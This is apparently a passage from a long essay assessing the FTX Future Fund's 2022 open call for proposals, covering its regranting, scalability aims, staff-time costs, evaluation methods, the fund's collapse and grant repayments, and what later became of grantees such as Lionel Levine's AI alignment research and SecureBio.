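The best evidence that they did comes from regranting. The staff thought most of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. The founders of the new projects seemed impressive based on their past work, although in July it was too early to judge what they would do next. One regrantor said that their first grant had led someone from the start-up world to found a nonprofit.

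In these cases, someone usually sought out the recipient. Braden Leach, the law student who chose biosecurity over a law firm, had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor came across it, liked it and contacted him. Leach might never have answered a public call, because he would first have had to see himself as someone with a project to propose.

The regrants are weaker evidence about people outside effective altruism. The fund chose regrantors who shared its values, and many of the people the regrantors knew probably did too. A grantee whom the fund's four staff members didn't know could still have spent years in the movement.

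### Whether they lacked only a description and money

Effective altruists had already argued about this in the comments on Khorton's *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* (2021). One commenter said that founders in the movement acted as if money was scarce because, in their experience, it was hard to get. If so, an easy application process should have brought in many good projects. Another replied that donors had unspent money partly because projects that would clearly improve the long-term future were hard to think of and even harder to carry out.

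In at least two cases, Beckstead and colleagues believed that the project ideas list had played a major role in shaping what an applicant proposed. One was Apollo Academic Surveys, which received $250,000 to collect the views of academic experts in many fields and publish them free online. This was close to the fund's idea of "expert polling for everything".

The other was a project by Good Judgment Inc, a company that employs superforecasters, to forecast trends from Our World in Data. Metaculus (2022), a forecasting platform that joined the project, announced that forecasters from both organisations would answer the same ten questions, covering one to 100 years ahead. The fund's list had asked for forecasts on a hundred charts, so the project it funded was about a tenth of that size.

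The staff mentioned "a couple of other cases" without naming them, so the list did much to shape about four of the 69 projects, although the fund also supported others closely related to it. A written idea can evidently steer a team that already has the right skills. Good Judgment, for example, had its forecasters before the Future Fund existed and needed only a reason to have them work on these charts.

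The list was less useful to people without a team. Many applicants could not say concretely what they would do, which fits the view that carrying out a project is harder than finding one to fund. Successful technology founders can often raise money elsewhere, and they have to give up a company or a good job to start something new. A short paragraph on a website and a quick form may have solved only the smallest of their problems.

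### Whether three weeks was enough

In the most popular critical comment on the July report, a reader called Locke_USA asked whether three weeks was enough time for people outside effective altruist networks to come up with a coherent, fundable idea, especially if they had full-time jobs. If it wasn't, Locke_USA argued, the results should not change anyone's mind very much about whether such founders exist.

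A 21-day call seems likely to attract mostly people who have a project ready, and most of them will already be in the field. Someone who first heard of the fund on launch day had three weeks to learn what it cared about, choose a problem, perhaps find a co-founder, and decide whether to leave a job, while someone already working on pandemic preparedness could write up an existing plan in an afternoon. The fund would therefore have received much the same applications whether there were few outside founders or many who needed more time.

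Limited publicity shortened the window further. Minh Nguyen heard about the fund only after the call had closed, and he was already looking for funding at the time because he was applying for a different fellowship. He thought he would never have found the Future Fund if he had been busy with a project, because he didn't check most of the places where it advertised. This is worrying for a call aimed at founders, since the most capable ones are often the busiest.

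Other people asked under the launch announcement whether they could still apply in April, and one asked in September when the fund would next be open. Before the deadline, a reader trying to fit the call into their plans for the year had asked how often there would be rounds, but Beckstead did not know yet. If the fund had announced a second round for the autumn, people who needed six months to prepare could have started in March.

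The call did reach a lot of people, however. A large majority of the 1,700 applications had little to do with the fund's aims, so many presumably came from people who had only just heard of it. More publicity of the same kind might just have brought in more such applications. But a longer deadline would have helped people who understood what the fund wanted and needed time to work out how to do it.

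### Whether the staff would have recognised them

The staff said that few good applications came from outsiders, but this depended on their own view of which applications were good. They shared most of their assumptions with applicants from effective altruism, who knew which problems worried the staff and how to describe a project in the fund's terms. An equally able outsider might have written a proposal that looked vague or off-topic to the staff. This could partly explain why they saw so few good applications from outsiders.

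MatthiasSa, the reader who had warned before the deadline that hurried reviewers might rely on applicants' eminence, also argued that potentially great applicants might skip later rounds if they thought the process was unfair. New communities could bring the movement talent and more sources of money, which it would miss out on if the fund kept choosing familiar names.

The published grants don't settle whether this happened. The staff were pleased to discover some people unfamiliar to the fund, but several of them worked at universities, including Virginia Tech and the University of Ottawa, and had credentials that a hurried reader could check. For most successful applications, Beckstead had also brought in two or more experts in the field, who would have been better than the staff at judging an unknown applicant. The fund's advisers also spent considerable time on borderline applications,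 but they probably never saw a proposal that both initial readers had dismissed.

### Massive and massively scalable

A massively scalable project is one that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively, but it can start very small. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars straight away. Beckstead and colleagues appreciated the ambition, but they wanted projects that "start out no larger than they need to be" and grow once they show signs of working, without becoming much less cost-effective.

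Suppose a team wants to test the sewage of 200 cities for unknown pathogens, at $500,000 per city per year. The team could submit a massive application for the full $100 million, or a massively scalable one for $500,000 to try one city, explaining why the method should work nearly as well in the two-hundredth city as in the first. If the method then proves useless, the funder has lost $500,000 and can spend the rest on something else.

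The fund's publicity probably encouraged the misunderstanding. The launch announcement said there was no limit on requests, the fund was willing to make big bets, and it could in principle spend $1 billion that year. The form asked how much money a project could use at its maximum scale. The announcement described projects that "could grow", but it didn't tell applicants to start small, and a reader could easily have concluded that a bigger request would do better.

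### Why the fund wanted scale

In May 2022, MacAskill explained why he thought effective altruists needed projects that could absorb more money. He assumed that donors sympathetic to the movement would want to spend only the return on their wealth, which at 5% a year after inflation came to about $2 billion a year. If the Future Fund gave away $300 million in 2022, that would be $1.2 billion less than the return on Bankman-Fried's and Gary Wang's fortunes. A project that could use large sums might therefore do more good in total than a very efficient small one, even if each dollar achieved less.

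A commenter on Khorton's post put the trade-off into a formula. With some simplifying assumptions, the good that a project adds is

(good done per dollar − good the same dollar would do elsewhere) × dollars spent.

A small project might do 10 units of good per dollar and be able to spend $10 million, while a large one might do 3 units per dollar and be able to spend $100 million. If a dollar spent elsewhere would do 1 unit of good, the large project adds 200 million units and the small one only 90 million. But if a dollar elsewhere would do 2.5 units, the large project adds 50 million and the small one 75 million. The case for scale therefore depended on there being so much money that the last dollar did little good. MacAskill himself warned that the movement's funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

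Scale can also become an end in itself. The January 2022 forum post *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* argues that people usually define a megaproject by how much money it uses, when they should care about how much it achieves. The Future Fund partly guarded against this by including the word "productively" in its definition, but its form had a question asking applicants for a dollar figure, which is much easier to inflate than to check.

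### Why scalable projects were rare

Khorton had given a reason to expect few of them. Most charities in the movement did research or advocacy, and it is hard to spend $100 million a year on office staff. A charity that spent half of that on staff costing $200,000 each would need to employ 250 people. GiveWell, one of the largest organisations in the movement, spent about $6 million in 2020, not counting the money it passed on to other charities. The Against Malaria Foundation spent $65 million that year because it was buying bednets.

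Linch thought the argument went too far, since 19 American universities each spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Another commenter replied that effective altruist organisations would find it hard to grow that fast because they often want employees who understand the movement's thinking in detail, and few people do. Both can be right, since a research institute can become enormous over several decades, but the Future Fund hoped for results sooner.

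Khorton also thought that running a very large charity takes skills that running a small one doesn't, such as negotiating contracts and managing supply chains. People tend to learn these skills in industry, government or large charities. The call's two main disappointments may therefore be connected, since the people best able to build a massively scalable project were probably the experienced outsiders who didn't apply. The applicants came from a movement that mostly knew how to run research groups.

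The staff's one clear example of a massively scalable project was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer programme to promising high school students. Awarding more scholarships would require more money and more good applicants, but not a new idea each time. The fund gave the fellowship $5 million through a staff-led grant, so the funding was not a result of the open call.

A few open call grants may still have gone to projects that could scale. Justin Mares received $140,000 to study whether electromagnetic radiation could inactivate viruses. The study was an inexpensive way to find out, and if the method worked, someone might eventually install the equipment in a very large number of buildings. The staff did not describe Mares's project as massively scalable, and it was only a feasibility study. But a project that might grow will often look like an ordinary small grant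 for its first few years, so it was early, in July, to conclude that the call had found no scalable projects.

### Where the call did better

The staff had feared that effective altruists would send them the same proposals they sent to the movement's other funders, such as EA Funds. Some of the proposals were new, interesting and large. Beckstead and colleagues named six sources of such proposals: Ray Amjad, Sage, Global Guessing, Nathan Young, Manifold Markets and Kevin Esvelt. Amjad got $300,000 to create an organisation that would find top young students around the world and connect them with support. Sage, Global Guessing and Manifold Markets all worked on forecasting.

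In biosecurity, the call found people whom the fund might otherwise have missed:

- **Protective equipment:** Michael Robkin, and Greg Liu at Virginia Tech, were working on better equipment to protect people from infection.
- **Pathogen sterilisation:** Besides Mares, the fund supported Emilio Alarcon at the University of Ottawa.
- **The Biological Weapons Convention:** The fund made grants for strengthening the treaty to a researcher at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank.

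It also gave $1.2 million to SecureBio to hire several key staff. SecureBio wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen every order for dangerous sequences. It was also working on an early warning system for outbreaks and on getting protective equipment to essential workers.

These grants suggest that an open call works when a field already has many trained people whose work is close to what the funder wants. Biology had plenty of them outside effective altruism, and a researcher with a laboratory and a partial plan can write a good proposal in three weeks. AI alignment had no comparable outside profession, and the staff's only example there was Lionel Levine, the mathematician at Cornell. Space governance was even more speculative. The staff had hoped that a few suggestions would prompt interesting proposals, but they got fewer than they wanted and made only two grants.

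The call seems to have been better at finding specialists than founders. Specialists could mostly continue their own work, or adjust it slightly to fit the fund's goals, while founders had to start from nothing.

The open call also covered three areas in which the Future Fund had made no staff-led grants by July: epistemic institutions, great power relations and space governance. It produced 14 grants in these areas, a fifth of its total. Regrantors made 20 grants in the same areas, so the call wasn't the only way to reach them, but regrantors had found much less to fund in biosecurity than had come through the call.

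### Value per hour of staff time

The call took about twice as much time as the staff had hoped. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they felt they could generate more than twice as much value per unit of time with their other activities. This was their main reason for being less excited about open calls, so their view depends largely on what they counted as value.

The Future Fund also reported that regranting took less than half as much of its team's time per dollar as the open call. Regranting distributed $31 million and the call $27 million, so regranting took less than about 57% as much time in total. Regranting produced 168 grants and the call 69, so the average regrant took less than a quarter as much staff time as the average open call grant.

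That is a big difference, but dollars per hour is a poor measure of value because a funder can improve it by writing larger cheques. Ought's $5 million was about a sixth of all regranted money. If regranting distributed exactly twice as many dollars per hour as the call, and approving Ought took almost no time, leaving out that one grant would reduce the advantage to about 1.7 times.

Staff-led grants would look even better by this measure, since just 25 of them totaled $73 million. But the staff had expected that other funders would largely have supported the best of these anyway, and thought experience had confirmed this. A grant that replaces another funder's money adds much less than its size suggests. The fund's broader claim was about value rather than dollars, so the staff may have allowed for this, but they did not publish a calculation.

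Some of the money is also hard to assign to one programme. The staff listed Manifold Markets among the interesting open call applicants but counted a $1 million investment in it under regranting. If they first noticed the company through the call, they credited regranting with an investment that came from the call. But a regrantor may have already known the company and would have recommended it anyway.

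In a comment on the July report, Dominik Peters asked whether the comparison included regrantors' time. Nobody from the fund answered. The fund paid more than 100 regrantors to do much of the searching and assessing, so counting only its own staff's hours would leave out a large part of the work. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by then, but they may have spent time looking for projects to fund.

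Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be difficult either way, because an open call presumably takes applicants much more time. If each of the 1,700 applications took five hours, applicants would have spent 8,500 hours, or more than 120 hours per grant. If each of 100 regrantors spent 40 hours, they would have spent 4,000 hours. These figures are invented, but they show that counting everyone's time might make the call look worse instead of better. Cotton-Barratt added that an hour of an applicant's time should not count the same as an hour of a grantmaker's. Some applicants would also have needed to write a plan anyway.

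The staff expected regranting to become still more efficient, because they had spent much of the time designing it and would not have to do that again. A second open call would also have needed less setup, since the fund already had a list of ideas, a form and a way of reviewing applications. But the fund would still have had to read the applications, which was probably most of the work.

Even if the twofold difference was real, it was an average. The staff did not expect their own grantmaking to be massively scalable, since they would pick the obvious opportunities first. An extra month of it might therefore have produced much less than the first. To decide whether to run another call, they needed to estimate the value of that extra month, which is harder than estimating the average.

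### How to measure what a grant achieves

The fund's experiments had no control group, and when the staff judged that one programme produced more value than another, they were comparing impressions of projects that were mostly a few months old. Parker Whitfill asked how much data they planned to collect and suggested methods from economics that could separate the effect of a grant from the quality of its recipients.

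One was a regression discontinuity design, which compares projects that barely got funding with those that barely missed it. The Future Fund could not have used the first reviewer's scores for this, because it rejected most applications that scored 6 or more, and there was no obvious cutoff score for funding. It would have needed a final score or vote, and a funding rule that it followed consistently.

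Another suggestion, from Whitfill, relied on the fund having partly randomised who took part in its regranting programmes. Economists often study courts that assign judges to cases at random. Strict and lenient judges then get similar defendants, so later differences between the defendants show the effect of the sentences. Whitfill thought the fund might similarly learn whether, for example, people who prefer to give larger sums make better grants. The comparison is imperfect, as Whitfill's wording allowed, because regrantors found their own projects instead of being assigned them at random. A generous regrantor might also have known better people to fund.

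The most direct method would have been to approve some grants at random. The fund could have taken 60 borderline applications and funded 30 by lottery. At the open call's average of about $390,000, this would have cost nearly $12 million. It would also have saved the staff from debating those 60 applications, the kind of work they complained about.

All three methods depend on assessing the projects later, which is harder for the Future Fund's goals than for most. Nobody can observe whether a grant made humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years, so assessors would have to rely on signs such as whether a project still existed or experts used its work. The benefits may also come mostly from one or two exceptional projects, and with only 30 projects in each group, chance would largely decide which group those fell into. A lottery would have been better at showing whether grants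 got projects started than at showing how much good they did.

### The decision not to repeat the call

In March, Beckstead told a reader that the fund would probably hold more open calls, depending on how this one went. By July, he and his colleagues had concluded that it went somewhat worse than expected. They still thought the return on their time and money was reasonable, and they were excited about some of the new projects, but they did not plan to hold another call in the next few months. They would reconsider when they had more capacity and a more efficient way to run one.

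The changes the staff were considering, such as using more outside reviewers and asking for more concrete plans, would mainly have made the open call easier to run. More concrete answers might have helped the staff recognise good outside founders, but none of these changes would have given those founders more time to prepare. Asking for more detail in the same three weeks could even have favoured people who already had finished plans.

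James Lucassen, a reader of the launch announcement, had proposed in April that the fund accept ideas continuously and assess them in rounds. Lucassen was too optimistic in thinking this would take the fund almost no effort, since someone would have to read whatever came in, but it would have answered Locke_USA's objection. The staff could also have chosen how many rounds to hold, and would not have had to promise most applicants an answer in two weeks.

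The fund became harder for strangers to approach. The staff discontinued their public forms for recommending grants, suggesting prizes and expressing interest, which had been less useful than they had hoped. Regranting would continue until at least the autumn, but the regrantors' names were still secret. For the rest of the year, the staff planned to test prizes and recruit founders themselves, and they had begun looking for people to run a start-up that the fund would initiate.

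## What became of the funded projects and the ideas

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Nearly all open call applicants had known their results since May, so the successful ones had more time to collect their money than people who won grants in the autumn. But approval did not guarantee payment, and anyone who had been paid had to consider whether to return the money.

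### Lionel Levine's group

Levine did move into AI alignment, and he was still working on it in September 2026.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, studied how to reconcile contradictory probability estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. These can't both be right, because they add up to 120%. Hess and Levine measure the incoherence as the distance to the nearest set of estimates consistent with the laws of probability. If distance means squared error, that set is 60% and 40%. They build on an earlier theorem that the corrected forecast scores better whatever happens. In this example, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

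This matters for alignment because language models sometimes produce false statements even when they seem to have the correct information, for example because the prompt contains a false statement. Other researchers had tried to find out what a model believes with a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability. They trained the probe so that its probabilities for a statement and its opposite would add up to one. Hess and Levine suggested using several probes and many related statements at once. If the resulting probabilities nearly obey the laws of probability, one might say that the model has beliefs on the subject. Otherwise, it may have none, or the probes may have missed them.

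A later project was more practical. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, a Cornell group that included Levine, ranked language models by how well their behaviour fits a written set of values, such as kindness. Nobody has an answer key for kindness, so the models judge each other. Two models respond to the same question, and a third decides which response fits the values better, without knowing who wrote it. The group then calculates each model's score from the equation

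t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij,

where T_ij is how much judge i trusts model j, and t_i is the judge's own score. A judge with a high score therefore counts for more. This looks circular, but there is only one set of scores that satisfies the equation and adds up to one.

In one experiment, the group gave five models five different personas. The persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21%. The models' judgements closely matched those of human evaluators. But the method relies on kinder models being better judges of kindness, and Chang and colleagues accept that this may not hold for every trait, such as speaking plainly. It also measures average behaviour, so it is not designed to find the rare but catastrophic failures that much AI safety research is about.

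By 2026, Levine was also trying to recruit others. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sorts open problems by branch of mathematics so that readers can go straight to their own field. One problem comes from a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The AI player learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. Levine asks how likely a small network is to make this mistake if the coin's position varies in a given fraction of the training games. He describes the problem as unsolved even for a network two neurons wide.

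The Math+AI @ Cornell lab's website lists four student projects that Levine helped to mentor in spring 2026. One was on a related question, how to tell what motivates a trained agent. His lecture notes have also reached other universities through Fields Academy's 2026–27 graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety*, which recommends them.

The Future Fund had wanted Levine to bring students and collaborators into alignment research, and he did. It is much less clear whether its $1.5 million made this possible. Reuters asked Cornell for comment for *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) and got no reply. Open Philanthropy paid for at least part of the later work, since Levine thanked it for a grant in the 2024 paper. It described its grant to Cornell as support for his alignment research, not as a replacement for lost FTX money. Levine's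 record is therefore good evidence that the Future Fund picked a suitable person, but weaker evidence that its grant achieved much.

### SecureBio and other grantees

The July 2022 report by Beckstead and colleagues recorded awards but not payments, so it doesn't show how much SecureBio, Apollo Academic Surveys, Non-trivial Pursuits or Ray Amjad had received by the time FTX collapsed. The recipients' own accounts would be better evidence.

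At least one part of SecureBio's plan continued. Its Nucleic Acid Observatory project works on the kind of early warning system for outbreaks that SecureBio had wanted to build. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Simon Grimm was expanding metagenomic sequencing there by early 2026. This work closely resembles the "early detection center" on the fund's list of ideas.

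Reevely (2022), in *FTX's charitable arm funded three Canadian scholars*, reported that in March 2022 the fund had listed a $250,000 open call grant for Emilio Alarcon, a biochemist at the University of Ottawa, to develop plastic surfaces that kill bacteria and viruses when exposed to visible light. Two weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, the university said that the project was advancing but would not say whether it had received the money. It still did not answer when Reevely (2023), in *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*, asked about repayment in February 2023.

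Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, after the Future Fund approved his application for $158,000. The fund had still not paid him by November. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left on 1 February, Howcroft reported. Howcroft did not specify whether Kettnaker had applied through the open call, but any open call grantee still waiting for payment in November faced the same problem.

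### Whether grantees had to repay

FTX's new managers were trying to recover money for its customers and other creditors. Under US bankruptcy law, they could seek to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which meant after mid-August 2022. Open call grantees who received their money within three months of a decision would mostly have avoided this rule. But the managers could also seek to recover fraudulent transfers made in the two years before the filing, a period that covers the Future Fund's entire existence.

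In February 2023, FTX asked people who had received money from the companies in the bankruptcy to return it by the end of the month. The Future Fund's grants could come from several sources, and FTX declined to tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation was part of the bankruptcy. Two open call grantees with similar awards could therefore have been in quite different legal positions, depending on who had paid them.

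Mark Felger, a lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of Future Fund grants between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and he expected many to "sit tight". One American student, however, was trying to return more than $150,000, and the University of Toronto, whose grant came from a regrantor, was returning all of its $492,119.

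Felger said FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. That period ended in November 2024, so a grantee who had neither settled nor faced a claim by then was probably safe.

Arthur Schafer, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, told Reevely that someone who accepts stolen property in good faith must return it after learning where it came from. He did not think universities should have detected FTX's fraud, which regulators and auditors had missed. But he thought they should have funds set aside to repay a grant even if the researcher had already spent it. That is reasonable to ask of a large university, but a new organisation that had spent its grant on salaries might have had to close to repay it.

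### What the surviving projects can show

Beckstead and colleagues assessed the open call about three months after most of the awards. They gave an early impression rather than a systematic evaluation of the 69 grants, and they resigned four months later.

The staff chose the grants to Levine, SecureBio, Non-trivial Pursuits, Apollo Academic Surveys and Amjad as examples of the call's results. These five grants total $4.25 million, about 16% of the call's money, and average $850,000, more than twice the average for the whole call. The staff presumably chose grants they were excited about, so even if all five did well, they would be a poor guide to how the other 64 did.

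Five grants is also a small sample. If only 55% of the call's grants had succeeded, five picked at random would still have about a 5% chance of all being successes.

Survival is also not a very good measure of whether the fund chose well. Kettnaker had to leave Cambridge because his money never came, which has nothing to do with whether he deserved it. Other projects may have survived because someone replaced the money. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had been relying on the Future Fund's support. A rescue by Open Philanthropy mostly shows that two like-minded funders agreed about a project.

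A researcher could in principle treat the collapse as a rough experiment and compare grantees who had received all their money with those who lost some or all of it, but the order of payment was not random. The staff had approved some of the strongest applications fastest, so the grantees who had been fully paid by November might have done better anyway.

The surviving projects also don't show what happened to the applicants the fund rejected, some of whom may have found other funding and done excellent work. Levine's career since 2022 shows that a hurried review could identify a promising newcomer to alignment, but not how many others it missed.

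### Later work on the AI ideas

Several AI ideas from the list and the competition resemble later work, though the people who did that work may not have got their ideas from the Future Fund.

Mark Xu's winning entry proposed detailed, realistic stories about how the present might turn into the future. The best-known later example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already written a similar piece, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, seven months before the competition. By 2025, donors had become interested in this kind of work. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists about $2 million from a funding round that year, including $1,535,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

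Elizabeth Barnes had proposed a company to supply high-quality human judgements for alignment research. Chang and colleagues describe several methods, developed between 2022 and 2025, that train a model to follow written principles using feedback mostly or entirely from other language models rather than people. EigenBench also relies on models for its judgements, but the group still needed people to check that the results made sense, which is closer to what Barnes had in mind. If models do most of the judging, the remaining human judgements have to be good enough to catch the models' mistakes.

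Toby Shevlane wanted tools that would let outsiders study powerful AI systems without being able to misuse or leak them. By early 2026, IFP was asking for something similar, and its list of wanted projects included ways for a developer to prove that its computers ran only models that had passed a given test, without revealing the models or their data. IFP mainly had in mind governments checking on companies and each other, while Shevlane wanted to give researchers more freedom.

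Progress was slower on one of the fund's own ideas, a prize for reverse engineering an entire image classifier with millions of parameters. Researchers have done this kind of analysis on much smaller networks. Levine describes networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 plus 4 makes 2. Researchers examined the inner workings of trained networks and found that the networks add by combining waves of different frequencies.

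In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem whether the geometrically simplest solutions must work this way. The smallest case worth studying has nine neurons and 135 adjustable numbers. A researcher can understand one trained network without solving this problem, but a solution would help explain why training should produce networks that people can understand at all. The fund's proposed prize concerned a network tens of thousands of times larger.

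### Recent calls for proposals

IFP's call also came with a list of wanted work, which covered preparation for advanced AI in general, including alignment. The call had no deadline and asked for a pitch of 200 to 400 words, compared with about 100 words for the project description on the Future Fund's form. IFP promised to start reviewing immediately and expected to spend 8 to 14 weeks with an author between accepting a pitch and publishing a full plan, whereas the Future Fund had aimed to decide on most grants within 14 days. IFP offered authors $10,000 and introductions to funders, so they would still have to raise the money for the project itself. It would also help turn a vague idea into a concrete plan and look for someone to lead it, both of which many Future Fund applicants had lacked. IFP's list included new kinds of funding calls that could cope with a flood of mediocre proposals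 written by AI agents. Such a flood would make a short, open form like the Future Fund's much harder to run today. For larger sums, alignment researchers could apply to the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It has since announced its first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million, several times the $5 million that the Future Fund's open call gave to AI.
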